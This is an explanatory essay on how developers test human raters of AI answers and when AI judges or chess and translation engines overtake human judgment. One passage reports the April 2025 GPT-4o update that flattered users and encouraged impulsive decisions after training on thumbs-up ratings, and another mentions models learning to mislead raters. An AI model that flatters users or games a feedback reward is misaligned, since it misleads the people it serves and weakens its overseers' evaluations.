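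High scores also make a test like this less useful for checking raters. At 96.3%, a model gets about seven of the 198 questions wrong, far too few to make 190 pairs. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes a wider shortage of tasks that are short, text-only, easy to grade and still done better by human experts than by models. It suggests giving up at least one of those conditions. Tests of raters should keep easy grading, but a developer could use longer tasks or tasks with images. In a quick test with the parts of an IKEA kit, the best models matched only about 40% of the pieces to the step in the manual that first used them. Unsolved mathematical problems are another option when a computer can check a proposed solution, because the answer key then doesn't depend on anyone being able to solve the problem.

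### When a good score misleads

Checkable tasks may be easier to judge than the rest of a rater's work. The programmers in Wen and colleagues' study could run the code, but a rater comparing two business plans has no similar test. As Epoch AI points out, tasks that matter in practice often have no short right answer. A score on checkable tasks is therefore more likely to overstate than understate how well raters do the rest of their work, at least where that work depends on finding hidden errors of fact or reasoning. The score may understate how well they judge tone or clarity, since someone who can't follow a proof may still be an excellent judge of whether a condolence letter sounds sincere.

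Developers sometimes measure agreement between raters instead, because it needs no answer key. But two independent raters who are each right 90% of the time on a choice between two answers will agree 82% of the time, and so will two who are each wrong 90% of the time. The 72.6% agreement among OpenAI's contractors would fit independent raters who are right about 84% of the time or about 16% of the time. *Beyond correlation* (2024) explains that common measures of agreement correct for random error but were not designed to find systematic error. In Wen and colleagues' study, the programming raters' verdicts had a correlation of 0.63 with one another but only 0.49 with the truth. Their correlation with a crude check, whether the program passed the two easiest tests, was 0.59.

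The answer key can also be wrong. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports on Epoch AI's audit of its own collection of very hard mathematics problems. The corrections raised all the models' scores but left their ranking broadly the same.

Errors in the answer key can make raters look worse or better than they are. Take raters who are right on 80 of 100 pairs. If the key is wrong on ten of the pairs they got right, they score 70. If it is wrong on ten of the pairs they got wrong, they score 90, because they made the same mistakes as the people who wrote the key. The inflated score is the more dangerous error, and it is more likely when the key comes from people with the same training as the raters. Automated tests reduce this risk, but people still have to write them, and lenient tests miss real bugs.

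Raters may also ask a chatbot for the answer. Wen and colleagues dismissed programmers who submitted ChatGPT-style verdicts during the trial round, and disabled copying in the program window so that nobody could paste the code elsewhere. Few employers watch raters this closely. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) is a survey of researchers on whether human data collection can continue under these conditions. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) covers cases where there is no answer key to check raters against.

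A rater who secretly uses a chatbot can do very well on a known-answer test. If the questions resemble GPQA's, the rater's score may approach the chatbot's, and the developer will wrongly conclude that the raters are reliable. The developer is then paying human wages for AI output, and gains little by combining these labels with an AI judge's ratings. To detect this, the developer can test some raters under supervision and compare their scores with those of unsupervised raters. It can also look at which pairs raters get wrong. Raters who fail on the same pairs as a popular chatbot, and succeed where unaided people usually fail, have probably been using it. If the developer allows raters to use AI in their normal work, the test should allow it too, but the score then measures the person and the chatbot together.

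### Approval without an answer key

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what its staff knew before the launch.

The model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly flagged flattery, and some were more worried about tone and style. OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of flattery, but the company had no launch test for it. It weighed the testers' unease against the users' approval and released the model.

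OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes had together caused the problem by weakening the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. One change added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable replies. The trial measured much the same thing as this new reward, whether people liked the replies, so it was poorly suited to revealing the fault.

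These users were not outmatched in the way Wen and colleagues' programmers were, and they may have reported quite accurately that they enjoyed the conversation. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll also distinguish user feedback from the labels of paid raters. They say user feedback has already led real products to mislead people, but they consider the evidence weaker for paid raters. The episode shows that approval can be a poor measure of quality in a product with hundreds of millions of users. It doesn't show that expert testers' doubts are reliable, because OpenAI does not say how often testers have had similar doubts about updates that turned out well. The company nevertheless promised to let such doubts block a launch, even when the trial figures look good.

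Questions with known answers could have caught some of the sycophancy. A tester can tell a model that Canberra is in New Zealand, or show it an incorrect sum and claim to be very proud of it, and count how often the model agrees. Raters can then compare the agreeable replies with the honest ones. This method doesn't cover a user who wants to hear that quitting their job tomorrow is a brave idea, because there is no known answer to check the reply against.

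## Testing raters when nobody knows the right answer

Most of the responses that raters judge have no answer key. A developer can still compare a rater's choices with those of more skilled people or AI judges, or with the rater's other choices. Most of these comparisons assume that some group of people is close to the truth, and that assumption gets weaker as models improve.

Machine translation has an unusually long record of such comparisons. A sentence has many good translations and no official best one, so researchers have always relied on judges. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs a yearly contest between translation systems, in which both people and scoring programs rate the entries.

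### Comparing a less skilled group with a more skilled one

The developer samples ordinary pairs of answers from the current model and gives every pair to two rater pools, such as crowd workers and professionals. Nobody sees which model wrote which answer. At least two professionals judge each pair so the developer can also measure how often professionals agree with each other.

Suppose two professionals agree on 75% of pairs, and a crowd worker agrees with a professional on 58%. If everyone makes mistakes independently, these figures reveal how accurate each group is, because two raters of accuracy *p* and *q* agree on this share of two-way choices:

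agreement = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

Professionals who agree with each other 75% of the time must each be right about 85% of the time, assuming they do better than chance. On that basis, the crowd workers are right about 61% of the time, and roughly ten of their labels match one from a professional.

If crowd workers agree with professionals as often as professionals agree with each other, the crowd may be just as good, or both groups may be missing the same flaws. Shared mistakes make both groups look more accurate than they are. Comparing agreement rates can therefore show that one group has fallen behind the other, but not that the better group still catches every flaw.

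In 2018, Hany Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft announced that their system translated Chinese news into English as well as professional translators did. Bilingual crowd workers had scored single sentences from 0 to 100, and the average scores of the machine and professional translations did not differ significantly.

Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, gave the same translations to professional translators who averaged almost 14 years' experience. They chose between the human and machine versions, sometimes for a single sentence and sometimes for a whole article. Those who could see the Chinese source preferred the machine version for 50% of single sentences and the human version for 41%, a gap that could easily be due to chance. When they judged whole articles, they preferred the human version 52% of the time and the machine version 37%.

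One article was about an app that the human translator always called "WeChat Move the Car". The machine translation used "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move" in different places. A rater who sees one sentence at a time can't notice the inconsistency. Professional skill didn't help raters judge meaning until they also had the context. A developer should therefore vary what raters see as well as who they are before giving up on a rater pool.

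Läubli and colleagues assumed that the human translations were better, and a reader who doubts this could interpret the result differently. The machine also translated each sentence separately, which was bound to cause flaws that show up in whole articles. Raters who saw only the English preferred the human version even for single sentences, by 51% to 32%.

*Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag et al., 2021) compared crowd workers with professional translators as raters of entries to the 2020 WMT contest. The professionals read whole documents and marked the type and severity of each error, and each error lowered the score. Their ranking of the systems differed substantially from the crowd's, and they clearly preferred human translations to machine ones. Measured against the professionals' marks, some automatic metrics (programs that score translations) also did better than the crowd workers,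 who by that standard had already passed the judging crossover.

### Ranking people among the automatic judges

A developer can also rank groups of people alongside AI judges. The developer picks one group's judgments as the reference, then ranks every other group and every AI judge by how closely they match it. No person may belong to two groups, because raters agree with themselves too easily, which would inflate the match between those groups.

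Proietti, Perrella and Navigli (2025), in *Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?*, did this with WMT data from 2020 to 2024. The reference was always a group of experienced annotators who marked errors using the method Freitag and colleagues had proposed. The other human groups were also professionals. Some marked errors the same way, and others used quicker methods, such as giving one overall score. The table shows how closely each contestant matched the reference group's ranking of translation systems, with 100 being a perfect match.

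| Year and languages | Best other group marking errors in full | Best group using a quicker method | Best automatic metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, English–German | 96.5 | 95.6 | 86.8 |
| 2020, Chinese–English | 92.1 | 89.3 | 72.6 |
| 2022, English–German | 94.5 | 66.6 | 94.9 |
| 2022, English–Chinese | 87.2 | 83.0 | 87.7 |
| 2023, English–German | 93.5 | 91.2 | 94.5 |
| 2023, Chinese–English | 95.5 | 86.3 | 93.2 |
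| 2024, English–Spanish | none | 80.1 | 86.1 |

People were well ahead of the metrics in 2020. In 2022 and 2023, the best metrics were statistically tied with the best human groups, and in 2024 two metrics were significantly ahead of the only human group. That group used a quicker method, so nobody knows whether a second group marking errors in full would have matched those two metrics.

Proietti and colleagues also tested how well metrics and people rank translations of the same passage, a task closer to preference labelling. On the 2023 English–German data, the leading metric scored 62.5% and the best human group 58.4%. Part of that gap may come from the measure, which favours the continuous scores that metrics produce over the limited set of scores that people use.

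The researchers give further reasons not to conclude that the metrics judge translations as well as people do. The 2023 English–German comparison covered only 145 passages, and most of its groups of human raters did no better than BLEU, an old metric that counts overlapping words, which suggests careless annotation. The translations may also have been too easy to judge. In 2024, a metric that assessed only fluency matched the professional raters, even though it couldn't detect when a fluent sentence had the wrong meaning. Harder texts might again show a difference between human raters and metrics.

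A metric can also rank high because it imitates the reference raters. Proietti and colleagues cite a team that achieved exceptionally high agreement by training its metric to imitate the particular raters who produced the reference marks. Such a metric would rank higher without getting better at recognising good translations.

### How long the translation raters lasted

The raters with the least skill and context stopped being useful first. By 2018, crowd workers scoring single sentences could not tell the best machine translations from professional ones. Professional translators did no better when they compared single sentences for meaning, but they could still tell the difference in whole articles. On the 2020 entries, some automatic metrics did better than crowd workers but worse than professionals who marked errors. By 2023, the best metrics did as well as those professionals.

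The crowd's failure on single sentences therefore came about five years before the first sign that metrics could match professional error-marking. The order is more certain than the interval, because the 2018 result is about telling machine translations from human ones, the 2023 result is about matching other professionals, and the languages differ. Each date is also when somebody ran a test, so the change itself may have come earlier.

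Later results are similar. In *CompactQE*, Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues found that open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters matched human rankings of translation systems better than human annotators matched each other. WMT's 2026 task for automatic judges seems to have reached a similar conclusion, judging by the title of its findings, "Compact open models are competitive quality evaluators" (cited in *Hy-MT3*, 2026).

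The organisers still use human judges. Their *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) used automatic metrics, but they announced that a human ranking would replace it because human evaluation was "more reliable". WMT (2026) also specified human evaluation for the 2026 contest.

Translation systems now use automatic judges to choose their own output. In *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026), Wu, Troshin and colleagues had a language model write several translations of each passage, then had AI judges compare them in pairs and vote for the one to submit. If the contest used similar judges, its scores would partly measure how well each system had chosen translations that such judges favour. The organisers of the 2025 contest warned of this bias. Human raters may still be worth paying after an AI judge overtakes them, because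 nobody has selected the translations to suit their particular mistakes.

### The Alternative Annotator Test

A developer who wants to replace raters with an AI judge needs a yes-or-no answer more than a ranking. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) describes a test that gives this answer for work without an answer key. The test checks whether the AI judge represents a panel of raters as well as the panel's own members do.

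At least three raters and the AI judge label the same items, usually 50 to 100 of them. The developer sets one rater aside and checks, item by item, whether that rater or the AI judge agrees with more of the remaining raters. This gives two shares:

ρ(AI) = share of items on which the AI judge does at least as well as the excluded rater

ρ(rater) = share of items on which the excluded rater does at least as well as the AI judge

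Ties count towards both. The AI judge beats that rater if the data show, beyond reasonable chance, that:

ρ(AI) > ρ(rater) − ε

The allowance ε accounts for the lower cost of AI labels. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for expert raters, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowd workers. The developer repeats the comparison for every rater, and the AI judge passes if it beats at least half of them.

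Suppose three crowd workers, Ana, Ben and Cara, each choose the better answer in the same 100 pairs. To compare an AI judge with Cara, the test excludes her and checks whether she or the judge agrees more often with Ana and Ben. The judge gains on a pair when it sides with Ana and Ben against Cara, and it loses when it contradicts all three workers. Every other pair is a tie. If the judge contradicts all three on eight pairs, it loses on those eight whichever worker is excluded.

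| Excluded rater | AI judge closer to the other two | Rater closer | Tied | ρ(AI) | ρ(rater) | t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 18 | 8 | 74 | 0.92 | 0.82 | −4.0 |
| Ben | 11 | 8 | 81 | 0.92 | 0.89 | −3.0 |
| Cara | 4 | 8 | 88 | 0.92 | 0.96 | −1.7 |

The last column comes from a standard test of significance:

t = (ρ(rater) − ρ(AI) − ε) / (s / √n)

Here *n* is the number of pairs and *s* is the standard deviation of the pair-by-pair difference. The more negative *t* is, the stronger the evidence for the AI judge. With ε at 0.1, the AI judge clearly beats Ana and Ben. Cara's result would be significant by itself, but not after a correction for running three tests. The AI judge beats two of the three raters, so it passes.

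It passes only because of the allowance. With ε at 0, it would not significantly beat any rater on the same labels. In Calderon and colleagues' experiments, almost every model failed on almost every dataset when ε was below 0.05, and almost every model passed when it was above 0.3. Passing therefore means the AI judge is good enough for the price. To find out whether the judge is past the judging crossover, the developer should set ε to 0 and, where possible, compare both the judge and the human raters with known answers.

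The more generous allowance for experts makes sense on cost grounds, but it could mislead someone who reads the result as a measure of skill. An AI judge can fail against crowd workers and pass against experts even when all the labels are the same. If those labels had come from experts, with ε at 0.2, the judge would have beaten Cara as well.

Calderon and colleagues tried six models, including GPT-4o, on ten datasets. All six failed on MT-Bench, where experts had compared chatbot conversations, but almost all passed on restaurant reviews. On pictures of skin lesions, the models judged colour well but asymmetry and irregular borders badly. The researchers also point out that a model can pass without any skill when one label is very common. In one set of summaries, human raters had given the top score for factual consistency 89% of the time, so a judge that always gave the top score would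 have passed.

A variant suits a developer who can afford only one expert. The expert labels a small sample, and the developer compares those labels with the AI judge's and a crowd worker's. Whichever of the two comes closer to the expert should label the rest.

The original test needs the same raters to label every item, which large labelling projects seldom arrange. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, removed this requirement. Their version draws three human labels for each item, measures how well they agree, replaces one at random with the AI judge's label and measures agreement again. It repeats this on several hundred random resamples of the items. Agreement runs from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect agreement, and with the recommended setting the permitted loss is:

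permitted loss = 0.1 × (1 − human agreement)

If human agreement is 0.60, for example, the AI judge may lower it to 0.56. About 100 items are often enough.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models as judges on 20 datasets. With the best prompting method for each model, the AI judges passed in 47% of cases, and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of the 20 datasets. Results depended more on the task than on how much people generally agreed with each other. On one dataset about loneliness, human agreement was 0.90, and replacing a rater with any of the AI judges lowered it to 0.61 or less.

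The test is least informative about people's preferences between AI-made images, videos or voices, because human agreement was below 0.2 on most of those datasets. When agreement is below 0.1, a judge that answers at random can pass, because there is almost no agreement for it to reduce. Omar and colleagues advise developers to run the test only when agreement is at least 0.2. Below that level, a pass may only mean that a noisy judge can replace a noisy rater.

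### When agreement with people is the wrong standard

Suppose the AI judge in the example improves and starts to notice flaws that Ana, Ben and Cara all miss. It now disagrees with all three on 25 pairs instead of eight, and it is right on all 25. If nothing else changes, it no longer beats any of the raters and fails the test, even though a judge that copied their mistakes would have passed.

Calderon and colleagues prove that when the test scores a judge by simple agreement with raters, the best possible judge always predicts the majority vote. This scoring is reasonable while the majority is the best available guide to the truth. Once the majority is often wrong, the test penalises an AI judge most for labels that correct the majority's mistakes, which are the most useful labels it can give.

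Agreement still works well as a test when people are accurate. Omar and colleagues checked their version on CIFAR-10H, a set of small photographs with known contents, where the average person is right 94% of the time. Eight of the nine AI setups that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. When they simulated a bias shared by people and the AI judge, worse judges still passed less than 5% of the time. Neither result covers a judge that is much more accurate than the panel, and Omar and colleagues list shared bias as a limitation of every test that relies on human labels.

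The same problem affects the translation rankings. Once metrics match a second group of professionals, a better metric's score may barely improve, because the reference group makes mistakes too. Proietti and colleagues ask whether the field can still measure progress. They suggest using harder texts, several annotators per translation and methods that produce stronger agreement between people. These steps would only delay the problem by improving the human reference.

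A developer can learn more from the disagreements than from the overall score. In the example, the developer could ask someone more skilled to investigate the 25 pairs on which the AI judge contradicts everyone, with plenty of time and without knowing who chose which answer. If that person usually sides with the AI judge, the panel has fallen behind on those pairs. This check is affordable because there are few pairs to review, but it fails if the expert makes the same mistakes as the panel.

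Circularity does no harm when the goal is to match the raters' taste. In Zhu and colleagues' study of graphic design, no ready-made AI judge agreed with the majority of five designers on more than 55% of comparisons. A small model trained on the designers' own ratings reached 61%, and the estimated ceiling for a single designer was 74%. So designers' ratings were still worth paying for if a developer wanted to please designers.

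### Checking whether judgments fit together

If a set of judgments contradicts itself, at least one must be wrong, even if nobody knows the right answer. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) used this idea to build tests for very strong models in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. If a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup, it must give the team at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. Someone who knows nothing about football can spot the error if the second figure is lower.

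The tester first finds inputs whose right answers must be related in a particular way, whatever those answers are. The tester then collects the model's outputs for those inputs and looks for cases that break the relation. Each case proves that at least one output is wrong, but not which one.

Fluri and colleagues tested the consistency of Leela Chess Zero, a chess program far stronger than any person. Leela scores positions from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. Rotating or mirroring a board without pawns or castling cannot change who is winning, but across 200,000 such positions, Leela's scores for the original and transformed boards differed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases and by more than 0.5 in only 0.09%. In one position from a master-level game, Leela's estimate of Black's winning chances fell from 68% to zero after Black played the move Leela had recommended.

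Giving Leela eight times as much search reduced the number of failures by only a factor of three to seven. A search program that hunted for contradictions found up to nine times as many as random sampling, so random sampling can miss many failures even when it finds a low failure rate. The researchers also found that GPT-3.5 was sometimes more likely to grant bail to a suspect who had committed more crimes.

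They tested models, but developers can use the same logic on raters. The simplest check shows a rater the same pair twice, some days apart, with the answers in the opposite order. Another asks for all three comparisons between answers A, B and C, and looks for a cycle in which the rater prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. If a rater is right with probability *p* on every comparison and errors are independent, the expected rates are:

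reversals = 2p(1 − p)

cycles = p(1 − p)

| Rater accuracy | Pairs reversed on second showing | Triples that form a cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 18% | 9% |
| 75% | 37.5% | 18.75% |
| 60% | 48% | 24% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 25% | 37.5% | 18.75% |

Both checks distinguish careful raters from guessers well, but can barely distinguish 60% accuracy from 50%. They also can't distinguish 75% accuracy from 25%. Someone who always picks the longer answer passes both checks, because they never reverse a choice or form a cycle. Consistency checks can therefore expose raters who are outmatched and guessing, but not raters whom a model has learned to mislead consistently.

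Zhu and colleagues combined a check for cycles with measures of how similarly the designers ranked the images and how large the majorities were. Together, the three measures help distinguish random ratings from a weak shared preference, and from two groups with clear but opposite tastes. Ratings on all nine design criteria differed from random ratings on at least two of the three measures. They recommend running such checks on any new preference dataset before training on it, which would keep a developer from paying to train a reward model on noise.

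### Ruling out other causes

Raters can become less reliable even when the model stays the same. They may be tired or upset, the guidelines may have changed, or experienced raters may have left.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suspect that stressful conditions can sway many raters at once. They use "rater state shift" to mean a lasting, systematic change in a rater's mood, attention or self-control during the work. The shift becomes a confound when the label reflects the rater's state instead of a stable judgment of the answers.

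A lasting shift does not average out as random errors do. Suppose raters normally choose a sympathetic answer over a more practical one 50% of the time, but 70% of the time under strain. If they give 40% of their labels under strain, the overall rate is 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 70% = 58%. Collecting more labels makes the developer more certain of the 58% but does not bring it closer to 50%.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe two ways this could happen. People may label violent or abusive material for a safety project and then move to preference work, or the preference task may itself contain distressing material. They suggest checking whether raters increasingly prefer answers that offer immediate, intense emotional validation. All of this is still a hypothesis, and most of the public evidence of strain comes from content moderation. Preference datasets often have timestamps but rarely record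 a rater's workload, breaks or earlier assignments, so a developer has to start keeping those records before problems appear.

The most useful precaution is to set aside pairs written by an older model and mix them into the raters' current work. The difficulty of these pairs stays the same, so if raters do worse on them, that suggests a change in the raters or their working conditions. If raters do worse only on the new model's pairs, that suggests those pairs are harder to judge. In the table, "worse" can mean less agreement with a more skilled group, more reversals, or lower accuracy on pairs with known answers.

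| Suspected cause | What to compare | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| A model that outmatches the raters | Old and new models' pairs, judged in the same week | Worse on the new model's pairs only |
| Fatigue | Pairs judged early and late in a shift | Worse late in the shift on both models' pairs, with recovery the next day |
| Distress | Raters randomly assigned to harmful material or neutral material beforehand | The first group's choices shift in one direction |
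| Changed guidelines | The same old pairs under the old and new guidelines | Choices differ between the two versions |
| Turnover | Only the raters who worked in both periods | The decline disappears |

Suppose crowd workers agree with professionals on 74% of the old model's pairs in January and 73% in June, but on the newest model's pairs agreement falls from 74% to 62%. Tiredness or new guidelines would probably have lowered agreement on the old model's pairs too. If agreement had fallen to 62% on both sets, replacing the crowd workers would be premature. Raters may remember old pairs, so the developer should keep enough of them to show each one rarely, or have the old model write new answers.

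Raters can do worse for more than one reason at once. New answers usually take more effort to judge, so tired raters may misjudge those first while still judging the old ones well. Before concluding that the model has outmatched its raters, the developer should give rested raters extra time with a sample of the new pairs. The translators in Läubli and colleagues' study could not tell human from machine translations by their meaning until they saw the whole article, so the raters should also get any context their usual task leaves out.

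## How long human judgment lasted in chess and Go

Chess and Go have the longest records of what happens to human judgment after machines overtake it. Judgment is also easier to check in these games than in tasks such as translation, because each game ends in a win, a loss or a draw. In May 1997, the IBM supercomputer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion. Skilled people could still improve on a chess program's choices for about another ten years, and for perhaps twenty in slow games. In Go, DeepMind's program beat a leading professional, and only 19 months later the company announced a stronger one that had learned without any human games.

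Like a rater, a chess player compares options and picks the one that seems best. A chess program, or engine, chooses by searching ahead and scoring the positions it reaches. We can test whether people still add anything by comparing an engine playing alone with an engine whose human partner may overrule it. Chess has reached the point of no added value when the partner no longer improves the results.

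### The years around Deep Blue

Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings. The gap between two ratings predicts the share of points that the stronger player will score, with a draw counting as half a point:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap / 400))

The Elo formula is the Bradley-Terry formula on a different scale. A player who is 200 points ahead should score about 76% of the points, and one who is 2 points ahead should score about 50.3%.

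Kasparov wrote in his history of computer chess that the machines of 1977 were better than all but the top 5% of people, according to Collins in *Garry Kasparov’s Deep Thinking*. So machines outperformed the average player at least 20 years before they outperformed Kasparov.

The crossover took several years even for the champion. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov (2010) recalls that he narrowly beat Deep Blue in 1996, lost the rematch in 1997, and tied two matches in 2003 against programs running on commercially available servers. In his view, matches between people and machines held little interest before 1994, when people were too strong, or after 2004, when machines were too strong.

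In 1998, Kasparov played the grandmaster Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in a match where each could consult a PC during the game. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess a month earlier, but with the computers they drew 3–3. Kasparov said the machines had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics. The sample is tiny, but something similar could happen to raters who share an AI assistant. If the assistant supplies the skill that separated experts from everyone else, experts' labels may no longer be worth paying more for.

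### People and engines in one team

Between 2005 and 2008, the PAL Group of Abu Dhabi sponsored eight "freestyle" chess tournaments, which any combination of people and engines could enter. Kasparov reports that in the 2005 event, a strong player with a fairly weak laptop could beat Hydra, a supercomputer built for chess. Two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won the tournament, ahead of teams with grandmasters. Kasparov concluded that a good method of working with engines could matter more than chess skill or computing power, though a single tournament is weak evidence.

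In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* (2013), the computer scientist Kenneth Regan compared 850 performances from the eight tournaments with about as many by engines playing alone in the same years. He analysed every game with Stockfish 4, an engine released that year, and measured how often each player chose the move Stockfish preferred. Ranked by this rate of agreement, freestyle entries took 8 of the top 10 places, 42 of the top 50 and 85 of the top 100. They did slightly worse than the engines on average error, which is how much worse a player's moves were than Stockfish's choices, by Stockfish's own scoring.

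Teams can match Stockfish's choices more often and still have a higher average error if the occasional moves where they differ are serious errors. Thinking time may also have mattered. The engine matches with the lowest average error allowed two hours for the first 40 moves, while freestyle players had 60 to 90 minutes for the whole game, plus 15 to 30 seconds per move. The study also treated Stockfish 4's evaluations as correct, so a team that saw further than the engine would have been marked down for it. The results suggest that people were still helping, but they don't show how much.

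Results of actual games avoid that problem. The correspondence grandmaster Arno Nickel directed a later freestyle event with 30 entrants. After 18 of its 29 rounds, teams of people and engines led engines playing alone by 53.5 points to 42.5, which corresponds to about 40 Elo points (Nickel 2014, *The Freestyle Battle 2014*).

Part of the teams' lead came from having the white pieces, which move first, in 54 of those 96 games. They scored 65% with White and 44% with Black, which averages just over 54%. If people added nothing, chance would still produce a lead at least that large about one time in eight. One engine had already caught up with the teams. Cryptic, a private program running on unusually powerful computers, won four games against them, lost four and drew 22.

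According to Nickel, people still contributed by preparing openings, deciding which positions deserved more thinking time, comparing engines that disagreed, and choosing between moves that an engine scored equally. They also used up time and made mistakes operating the software.

In one game, Erdogan Günes could have won by giving check with his queen. Several engines scored the move as roughly a draw, so he trusted them and traded into an equal endgame. While Günes was thinking, his opponent noticed another engine, Komodo, analysing the check and realised how strong it was. In later tests on one computer, Stockfish needed three minutes to find the winning move, and Houdini needed 80 minutes to rate it even slightly above the alternatives. Consulting another engine could have helped Günes more than his own chess knowledge.

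A human-led team won the 2014 Freestyle Battle. The Week in Chess' *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014* (2014) lists Anson Williams and his helpers first, with 20.5 points from 29 games.

### When both players have an engine

Correspondence chess players have days to think about each move, and their international federation lets them use engines. If both players copied a strong engine, almost every game would be a draw, so the number of wins roughly measures how much the players add to the engines.

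Hans Berliner won the fifth world correspondence chess championship in the 1960s with a score of +12, meaning he won twelve more games than he lost. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards (2023) recalls scoring +9 in a North American event as late as 1996, when commercial engines were too weak to have much influence. He won the 32nd world championship, which ran from 2020 to 2022, with a score of only +2. He needed a tie-break, and one of his two wins came from a clerical error.

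Of the 136 games in that final, 119 were draws, and one player lost 13 of the other 17. The other 16 finalists drew 116 of the 120 games they played against each other. *Not all draws are the same* (Nickel, 2025) reports that draws now make up about 98% of games in many correspondence tournaments.

Edwards describes an earlier game in which he judged a position better than the engines of the time did. He was playing White against Carlos Cruzado Duenas, and they had reached a position from a 2014 book on the opening. Both the book and the engines recommended castling on move 21, which would leave White a pawn ahead. But each side would have one bishop, White's on light squares and Black's on dark. Black could block White's pawns on dark squares, where White's bishop could never attack, and the extra pawn would be worthless.

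Edwards moved his rook to b5 instead. The game still reached an endgame with bishops on opposite colours, but with rooks on the board and a winning position for White. The engines could not search far enough ahead to tell the two endgames apart, but Edwards understood what kind of position each line would lead to. He won on move 77. This is his own account of a single game, but it is a clear example of a person improving on a stronger player's choice.

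In 2017, Edwards found a new move against Evgeny Lobanov, then the Russian correspondence champion. The move seemed to lose a piece in a shallow search, which may be why both people and engines had missed it. Edwards calls the idea "human inspired and computer confirmed". A month after the game ended, the former world champion Viswanathan Anand reached the same position and played a different move.

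By the 2020 final, even a good human plan might not be enough to win. Against Sergey Osipov, Edwards planned to lure one of Black's pawns forward until he could break through on the other side of the board. He got the pawn halfway there, but the next step would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or pawn move, which would have let Osipov claim a draw. He tried another way and drew after 119 moves. He thinks slow manoeuvres like this may be the main hope left for human players.

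Edwards ran his favourite games from earlier years through neural-network engines and found serious errors in almost all of them. Nobody had been able to see those errors when he played the games. Old preference labels may contain similar mistakes that only a better judge will find.

The draw rate could hide a small human contribution. If 98% of games are draws, a player who wins all the others still scores only 51%, equivalent to a lead of about 7 Elo points. In November 2025, 13 strong correspondence players began a tournament with a more sensitive scoring system. A draw counts 3–1 in favour of a player who finishes with more material, and 2–2 if neither does. The organisers want to know whether this can separate players who would otherwise tie.

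### The end of hand-written evaluation

Before neural networks became standard, programmers also put a great deal of human knowledge into chess engines by writing the rules for scoring a position. A typical rule might add points for a rook or subtract points for an exposed king. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) describes the strongest chess programs as so closely tuned to chess that adapting them to other problems would take significant human effort.

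Stockfish is a free chess engine developed by volunteers. In 2020, its twelfth version introduced a neural network that learned to score positions from examples. The first networks learned from scores that Stockfish had produced with its hand-written rules and a search, so human judgment still indirectly influenced the networks that were replacing it.

The developers left the old rules in the program for five releases, then deleted them from the development version in July 2023. *Stockfish 2023071120 NNUE for Windows and Linux* reproduces their reasons. They had hoped the rules would suggest improvements to the network or the search, but this never happened. Stockfish used the rules only when one side was so far ahead in material that the game was nearly decided, because speed then mattered more than accuracy. For this small benefit, the developers had to maintain about a quarter of the program's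 code.

Stockfish's developers measured how much the engine's human-written rules helped before removing them. In one test of 100,000 games, the version without the rules won 24,916, lost 25,592 and drew the rest, a loss of 2.35 Elo points. In two more tests of the same size, the loss was about 1.7 points. The developers accepted this loss and suggested that removing the rules might lead someone to build a faster, less accurate network for certain positions. Stockfish 16.1, released in February 2024, permanently dropped the rules and included a second network that quickly scores easily decided positions.

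The rules were thus still adding a little strength when the developers removed them. Labels can likewise stop being worth collecting while they still add some value, particularly if managing the raters takes time that a developer could spend on something better.

The dates for chess depend on what people were contributing and how much time they had.

| What people contributed | Late evidence that it helped | Evidence that its value was nearly gone |
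|---|---|---|
| Playing against the best machines | Kasparov ties two matches in 2003 | Kasparov sees little interest in such matches after 2004 |
| Guiding an engine in a game lasting a few hours | Teams lead engines narrowly in 2014 | The engine Cryptic draws level with the teams in 2014 |
| Guiding an engine over months | Edwards finds a new winning idea in 2017 | All but four of 120 games between 16 finalists end in draws, 2020–2022 |
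| Writing rules to score positions | The rules are worth about 2 Elo points in 2023 | Stockfish's developers delete them in 2023 |

### Go with and without human games

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board to surround territory. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one in March 2016. Nautilus reports that researchers first trained earlier versions of AlphaGo to imitate the moves in 100,000 games by top amateurs. The program then played against itself and learned from the results.

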